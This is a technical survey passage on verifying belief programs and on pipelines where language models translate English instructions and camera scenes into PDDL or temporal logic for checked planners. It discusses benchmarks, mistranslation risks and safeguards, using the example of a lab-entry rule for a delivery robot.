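Belle and Levesque proposed belief programs in 2015. Unlike the agents in the PRISM translations, an agent running a belief program uses probabilities itself, because every condition in the program refers to its degrees of belief. Any action or sensor reading may be noisy. The agent has a model of its sensors and motors, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after each step.

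Liu and Lakemeyer (2022), in *On the Verification of Belief Programs*, give the example of a robot looking for coffee along a line. The coffee is at position 2. The robot starts at 0 or further left, but believes that it is at 0 or 1, with equal probability. Here *h* is its position:

```
while B(h = 2) < 1 do
    while Conf(h, 0.5) <= 0.5 do
        sense_coffee
    move_east(1)
```

*Conf(h, 0.5)* is the robot's degree of belief that it is within half a unit of its average estimate. So the robot senses until it is fairly sure where it is, tries to move one unit east, and repeats this until it is certain it has reached the coffee. Each attempt has a 50% chance of leaving it where it was.

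At first, both possible positions are within half a unit of the average, so the robot moves. It now believes that it is at 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. This is too uncertain, so it uses its sensor. The sensor reports coffee 80% of the time at position 2 and 10% of the time one unit away, but the robot's model wrongly treats it as perfect. A single positive report therefore makes the robot certain that it is at position 2.

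If the robot really started at 0, it has reached position 1 with probability 0.5, where the sensor gives a false report with probability 0.1. So with probability 0.05, the robot becomes certain within two steps that it has found the coffee. This belief is always wrong, because one move from 0 cannot take the robot beyond 1.

One property that Liu and Lakemeyer check is whether this probability is at least 0.05. A higher probability here would only mean more false certainty, even though someone who wanted the robot to find coffee quickly would hope for one. Their property language allows statements about the robot's beliefs but not about its position, so it cannot express how often the certainty is justified. AJPF's belief properties have the same limit.

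With the correct sensor model, the robot's degree of belief after one positive report would be

(1/4 × 0.8) / (1/4 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.1) = 0.8

It would carry on, but it would never stop, because with this sensor it can never completely rule out position 1. The programmer would have to replace the test for certainty with a threshold such as 0.95 and accept some false stops.

Liu and Lakemeyer also show that verifying belief programs is undecidable: no algorithm can give the right answer for every program and property. Their proof uses probabilistic automata, machines that move at random between a finite number of states as they read letters. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether some sequence of letters takes it to an accepting state with at least a given probability. For each machine, Liu and Lakemeyer construct a belief program that imitates it,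 choosing letters until the program's degree of belief that the machine is in an accepting state reaches the given probability. An algorithm that could verify all belief programs could therefore also decide this question for every machine.

Simplifying the programs does little to make the problem decidable. It remains undecidable when the effects of actions are the same in every situation but the probabilities of their outcomes can vary. It also remains undecidable when the effects can vary but the probabilities are fixed, even though fixed probabilities rule out sensors. It is not known whether the problem is decidable when neither can vary.

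Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable. An algorithm can check whether the robot is certain within two steps, but it may not be able to check whether the robot is eventually certain. Liu and Lakemeyer group the possible starting situations into a finite number of types (three for the coffee robot), and PRISM or Storm can then check one finite model for each type. These models grow quickly because they distinguish between histories. Each step of the coffee robot has two possible outcomes, so twenty steps allow about a million histories.

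### Proofs about numerical beliefs

AJPF can check properties without a step limit because its agents have a finite number of belief combinations. Ten yes-or-no beliefs have 1,024 possible combinations, while ten beliefs held by degree, each rounded to the nearest tenth, have 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion. A complete description of how ten statements depend on one another takes 1,023 separate probabilities.

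A team that wants only a proof about the agent's decisions can avoid most of this growth. If guards only compare degrees with thresholds, the team can give AJPF one yes-or-no input for each comparison, such as "the degree of *road_clear* is at least 0.99". AJPF would also explore combinations of inputs that no set of probabilities could produce, but this only adds computing time.

Such a proof could show that the car continues only if its degree of belief in a clear road is at least 0.99. If the degrees are calibrated and the plan tests nothing else, at most 1% of the decisions to continue are made when the road is not clear. This can be a weak guarantee when hazards are rare. Suppose a pedestrian is ahead in 200 of 10,000 decisions. The car could continue 9,800 times and still meet the 1% limit if it drove on towards 98 of the pedestrians, about half of them. Prediction sets calibrated on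 pedestrian images directly limit the share of pedestrians the car misses.

Calibration matters more when an agent combines several readings, because errors in the assumed rates compound. Suppose smoke raises the rescue robot's miss rate from 5% to 30%, but its Bayesian network still uses 5%. After two sweeps without a report, the robot calculates a 2.3% chance that somebody is in the grid, when the real chance is 46%. Its guard lets it leave because the calculated chance is below the guard's 5% threshold.

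## Language models that translate instructions and scenes for a checked planner

Programmers wrote the goals and plans of the verified agents described so far, and engineers built detectors for the facts those agents needed. Language models can now do part of both jobs. One model translates an instruction in ordinary English into a logical formula, and a vision-language model answers questions about camera images. A conventional planner then searches for a plan that satisfies the formula, and a model checker can prove that the plan does so.

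### One instruction through the whole chain

Suppose a robot has to take a tray to a bench in a laboratory, and somebody tells it: "Do not enter the lab while anyone is inside." The system handles the instruction in four steps:

1. A language model translates it into temporal logic as □(occupied → ¬enter), which means that whenever the lab is occupied, the robot does not go in.
2. Software turns the symbol *occupied* into the question "Is anyone in the lab?", and a vision-language model answers it from the latest camera image.
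3. A planner finds a plan that delivers the tray without breaking the rule. The robot goes to the door, waits until the answer is "no", enters and puts down the tray.
4. A model checker confirms that the plan satisfies the formula in every run, whatever answers the vision-language model gives.

The robot treats the answers as beliefs, so in AJPF's notation the last step establishes □(B occupied → ¬A enter), which means that the robot never enters the lab while it believes the lab is occupied. This holds even if the translation is bad or an answer is false, because the property covers only the robot's beliefs and actions, not the original sentence or the people in the lab.

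For example, the language model might write ¬enter U ¬occupied, which means the robot does not enter until the lab is empty. The two rules sound nearly alike in English, but the "until" formula no longer restricts the robot once the lab has been empty for a moment. If the lab is empty at 9:00, while the robot is still on another floor, a technician can walk in at 9:05 and the robot can follow at 9:10. The model checker would correctly report that the robot's plan satisfies the formula.

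Suppose the translation is right, but the technician is kneeling behind a bench and the vision-language model outputs "no". The robot enters, and the proof still holds, as it did for the agent whose classifier missed the barrel.

Some mistranslations are easier to notice because they make the planner fail, which gives the operator a reason to look at the formula. For example, □(occupied → ¬in_lab) requires the robot to be outside the lab whenever anyone is inside. No plan that delivers the tray can guarantee this, because somebody may walk in while the robot is putting it down.

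### LLM+P and the planning language

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, introduced this division of labour for planning tasks. Their system uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits a task into two files. The domain file defines the available actions, with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal. In PDDL, the lab rule could be a precondition in the domain file:

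```
(:action enter_lab
   :precondition (and (at robot door) (not (occupied lab)))
   :effect       (and (in robot lab) (not (at robot door))))
```

LLM+P assumes that an expert has already written the domain file. GPT-4 writes the problem file, with one worked example to imitate, and a planner called Fast Downward searches for a plan. GPT-4 then translates the plan back into English.

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. GPT-4 alone, given a worked example, found correct plans for 30% of the block-stacking tasks and none of the bartending tasks. With the planner, it solved 90% of the block-stacking tasks and all of the bartending tasks. The combination solved none of the floor-painting tasks, and without the worked example it solved no tasks in any domain.

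One problem file that GPT-4 wrote without an example contained two mistakes. It used a made-up predicate, *empty*, and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table. Both mistakes hinder the planner, because the domain doesn't define *empty* and the robot can't pick up a block that isn't on anything.

A similar omission in the lab problem would be more dangerous. PDDL treats every fact missing from the initial state as false, much as Gwendolen treats a missing belief. If the model leaves out *(occupied lab)*, the precondition of *enter_lab* holds and the planner sends the robot straight in. The planner exposes an omission only when the plan needs the missing fact, since leaving out a fact that would have blocked the plan makes the task easier.

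### Parseable, solvable and correct

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) argue in *Planetarium* that a model can write a solvable problem that has nothing to do with the user's request. Researchers had often judged a translation by whether a planner could solve the resulting problem. The *Planetarium* benchmark contains 145,918 pairs of descriptions and PDDL files from three domains, and measures whether a translation is parseable (valid PDDL), solvable (a plan exists for it) and correct (it describes the same planning problem as the reference file).

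Two correct files can look different. With three blocks, the goal "b1 is on b2 and b2 is on b3" implies that b3 is on the table, nothing is on b1 and the robot's arm is empty, so a file may list these facts or omit them. The benchmark's algorithm therefore adds every implied fact to both goals, turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, and tests whether renaming the objects can make the graphs match. Zuo and colleagues prove that the algorithm accepts two files exactly when they describe equivalent problems.

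In 2024 the three measures differed widely. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, have since tested newer models on the same domains.

| Model | Parseable | Solvable | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024 test) | 96.1% | 94.4% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 65.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

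GPT-4o had one attempt at each task. The other models had up to three, with automatic feedback after each failure. The feedback made little difference to the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which were already correct on the first attempt in 93.2% and 96.7% of tasks.

So the 2024 figure no longer describes what good models can do, at least in these domains. The new tests used only about 60 tasks, and a perfect score on 60 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 6%, at 95% confidence. The tasks are also easier to translate than a spoken instruction. Two of the domains are standard teaching examples, so the models have probably seen many similar files in training. Many descriptions also spell out each fact, as in "b1 is on the table".

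All 59 files that GPT-5.5 completed passed every check that Rosa and colleagues could run without the reference answer, including a review by a language model. But four of them described a different problem from the reference.

Correctness is harder to measure for tasks that involve durations and quantities. With one worked example, the same checks accepted 97% of GPT-5.5's files and all of Opus 4.7's, but only 13% and 22%, respectively, matched the reference. That comparison is strict, so a file that fails it may still be a faithful translation. No equivalence test covers these domains, so the real error rate is unknown.

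Planetarium and LLM+P both give the model the domain file, but a robot that accepts new rules in English needs a model that can also write preconditions. *NL-pddlgym*, a benchmark introduced in *PDDLCoder* (2026), tests this ability by withholding the predicates, preconditions and effects.

Translation of the lab instruction could also go wrong because a classical PDDL goal describes only the final state, while the instruction restricts the whole journey. A model that forced it into a goal might write *(not (in robot lab))*, which a robot could satisfy by driving through the occupied lab and out the other side. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested whether models recognise such cases. Employees of their company wrote 90 goals, half of which the given domain could not express. Six models from 2025 handled between 92%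 and 96% of the goals correctly. Each model wrote a formula anyway for two to four of the 45 inexpressible goals. An earlier prompt, which didn't explain why a goal might be inexpressible, had produced many more of these errors.

### Rules about time

Temporal logic can express the lab rule directly. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) built software that turns an English requirement into a controller for a simulated two-wheeled vehicle. A language model translates the requirement into a temporal logic formula, and the user approves it. The software then combines the formula with a finite model of the vehicle and computes a controller that satisfies the formula.

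The translation test used 1,475 randomly generated formulas, each paired with four English versions. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 67.7% of the sentences into an equivalent formula, and GPT-5.5 translated 62.8%. Opus 4.7's rate was 48.4% when the sentences were instructions to the vehicle about coloured regions on a map. The software was more reliable at the next step. It found a controller for 97.3% of the correct translations that it supported, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula.

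Most real instructions are simpler than these random formulas. Some of the formulas have as many as 80 symbols, whereas □(occupied → ¬enter) has five, and accuracy falls as formulas grow. The wording of the English sentences also made the task harder. Language models had written most of them by paraphrasing literal versions. The researchers reviewed the sentences that every tested model got wrong and rewrote 29% of all the paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points.

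### A vision-language model as the source of facts

Even with a perfect formula, the planner still needs facts about the scene, such as whether the lab is occupied. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models as the source of these facts. A fixed template turns each fact into a question, so *(holding bowl)* becomes "Is the agent holding a bowl?". The model first answers a question about every visible fact, which gives the planner its initial state. The model then checks the preconditions before each action and the effects afterwards. If an answer doesn't match the plan, the model describes the whole scene again and the planner makes a new plan.

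For comparison, the researchers also let the models choose the actions without a planner. They averaged the results over five openly available models, with 75 tasks in each domain.

| Role of the vision-language model | Stacking blocks | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies facts to a planner | 46% solved | 5% solved |
| Chooses the actions itself | 9% solved | 34% solved |

With blocks, the stronger models were almost always right about which block was on or beside another. In the simulated house, even the strongest were right less than 90% of the time about whether something was open, within reach or next to something else. One task can require up to 120 answers. If each answer had an independent 99% chance of being right, all 120 would be right only 30% of the time.

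The models' direct success on household tasks is weaker evidence of good perception than it seems. One model solved 24% of them whether it was given the camera image or a blank one, apparently because it could guess what such tasks usually require. A similar guess about a lab would not help on the rare evening when somebody stays late.

The planner often reached a dead end when a model wrongly reported that a precondition was false, and it kept attempting an impossible action when the model wrongly reported that one was true. In one run, the model described an open window as closed, so the planner tried to open it. The simulator blocks such actions, so the mistake only wasted time, but a real lab's door opens whether or not anybody is inside.

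A real robot would also lack the simulator's records, which Merler and colleagues used to fill in facts outside the camera's view. They tested GPT-5.2 for reference and found the same contrast between the two domains and little overall difference from the older GPT-4.1. Newer models may well do better, but an engineer would have to measure that for the particular question and room.

### Checks on a translated formula

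Several checks can catch mistakes before the robot acts. The table shows how they apply to an undeclared name (*busy* instead of *occupied*), the "until" rule, an initial state that leaves out *(occupied lab)*, and a false answer about the camera image.

| Check | Undeclared name | "Until" rule | Missing fact | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and types | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
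| Planning and plan validation | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Agreement between samples | If samples differ | If samples differ | If samples differ | If samples differ |
| Back-translation that a person confirms | Caught | If the person notices | If the person notices | If the person can see the lab |

A syntax and type check compares every name and argument with the domain's definitions. It addresses a common failure. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that general-purpose models such as GPT-4o often wrote valid formulas with invented or unsuitable names. A name that exists but refers to the wrong thing, such as *occupied(office)*, still passes the check.

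A validator such as VAL, which Rosa and colleagues use, replays the plan and checks that each action's preconditions hold and that the plan reaches the goal. It tests the plan only against the problem file, so it can't detect when the file describes the wrong problem.

**Agreement between samples.** The system asks the model for several translations and checks whether they are logically equivalent. Comparing their text isn't enough, because □(occupied → ¬enter) and □¬(occupied ∧ enter) are the same rule. As with the pedestrian detector's voting over frames, agreement is weaker evidence when the errors share a cause. If the wording of the instruction leads the model to the "until" version, every sample may contain it. A conformal cut-off like KnowNo's could set how much disagreement makes the robot ask for clarification.

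Bayat and colleagues convert the formula back into English with fixed grammatical rules and ask the user to approve the result. A language model adds an explanation, but the user's approval applies only to the rule-based text. This is a sensible precaution, because a language model might hide an error by rewording the formula to match what the user originally said. But the literal text can be hard to judge. For example, many people would approve "the robot does not enter the lab until the lab is not occupied". Bayat and colleagues leave measuring the effect of human confirmation to future work.

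Some evidence suggests that human help makes translation more accurate, though it doesn't eliminate errors. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites a temporal-logic translator that was right 86.1% of the time when users helped resolve ambiguities and 44.4% of the time when they didn't.

A concrete question would probably work better than a paraphrase. If two sampled formulas differ in meaning, software can find a sequence of events that one allows and the other forbids. The robot could then ask a question that people can answer without knowing any logic, such as "If the lab is empty at nine and somebody comes in at five past, may I enter at ten past?"

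Rosa and colleagues also use a language model as a critic, which compares the file with the original description. For GPT-4.1-mini, they reviewed 24 of the critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13, about as many as expected by chance. The critic had accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. Such unreliable feedback can make files worse. In one group of domains, the share of files that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57% after the model tried to repair them.

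### Letting a model propose beliefs

A language model can also pass on what people tell the robot. In *ChatBDI*, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2025) present a system designed to add conversation to existing agents written for Jason, the AgentSpeak interpreter, without changing the agents' source code. They describe ChatBDI at greater length in *Let Me Talk to You!*.

When a colleague says, "Everyone has left the lab," ChatBDI first classifies the message, for example as information, a question or a request. It then turns the message into an embedding and looks for the closest match among the agent's beliefs and plans. A language model uses the match as a template for a formal message in KQML, a language for communication between agents. Replies go through the reverse process.

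Because the template comes from the agent's own program, the agent is less likely to receive a name it doesn't recognize. But the closest match here may be *occupied(lab)*, the opposite of what the colleague said. Embeddings mostly capture a sentence's topic, so contradictory sentences often have similar embeddings. The language model still has to get the negation right. By default, a Jason agent adds the content of an informative message to its beliefs, labelled with the sender's name.

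The agent's plans are still symbolic, so a proof about them remains valid as long as it covered the beliefs that messages can add. NatBDI, another system that *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes, instead expresses beliefs and plan conditions as English sentences and uses a neural network to determine whether the beliefs imply a condition. An error by the network can trigger the wrong plan even if every belief is true.

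Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, argues for a stricter boundary. Generative models may propose beliefs and draft plans, but the surrounding software decides by explicit rules whether to adopt them, and records where each one came from. BDI agents already have a natural place for such rules. As Agiollo and Omicini explain, a belief revision function checks that new percepts don't contradict the agent's existing beliefs. That alone would not stop a false report of an empty lab, which usually contradicts nothing. A designer can ask for more:

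```
lab_empty :- proposed(nobody_in(lab), Time),
             recent(Time), whole_room_visible(Time),
             badge_count(lab, 0).
```

Here the vision-language model only proposes that nobody is in the lab. The agent believes *lab_empty* if the image is recent, the camera covers the whole room, and the badge reader at the door has counted as many people out as in. The designer could also require a minimum confidence score. If the plan for entering has the guard B lab_empty, AJPF could verify

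□(A enter_lab → B lab_empty)

The rule and the proof together show that the robot enters an occupied lab only if the model and the badge reader are both wrong. Suppose that when a lab is occupied, the model misses the occupants 5% of the time and the badge count is wrongly zero 2% of the time. Both errors occur together 0.1% of the time if they are independent, and at most 2% of the time however they are related. Either figure is lower than the model's 5% error rate alone, and an engineer can measure both error rates without examining the language model's internals. The drawback is that the robot waits outside an empty lab whenever somebody has left without using their badge.

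Explicit rules can screen formulas too. The system could accept only formulas that fit a template an engineer has approved, such as "never [action] while [condition]". It would then reject the "until" rule, although the model could still fill in the wrong condition.

### What the speaker meant

The most serious objection to the whole chain is that a formal check can compare only formal things. A model checker compares a plan with a formula, and Planetarium's algorithm compares one file with another. The speaker's intention is not written in a formal language, so neither method can check a translation against it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* makes the related point that evaluation relies on reference formulas or runs that do not exist for a new domain.

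Often the speaker hasn't settled the details either, such as whether "anyone" includes a second robot, or whether the rule still applies if a technician has collapsed and the robot is carrying the first-aid kit. Translating the rule into a formula requires an answer to each such question, and the person who confirms the formula will consider only the cases that come to mind.

Formulas written by people have the same weakness. Specialists wrote the published crosswalk requirement that a fast car could satisfy by skipping a cell. But specialists write a requirement once, and colleagues can review it before anyone relies on it. A robot that takes spoken instructions gets a new formula with every sentence, and the person speaking often can't read the formula.

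The practical alternative is to measure how often translations are wrong, as engineers do for perception, but the two kinds of error have different consequences. Suppose a translator gets 2% of standing rules wrong, and the vision-language model alone misses the people in an occupied lab 5% of the time. Of 100 robots, about two will follow a wrong rule every day until somebody notices. The other 98 have the right rule, but each will still enter about one in 20 of the occupied labs it reaches. A person can spend a few minutes testing a rule that will apply for months. Nobody can do that for every camera image, so the robot needs a second source of information about who is in the room.
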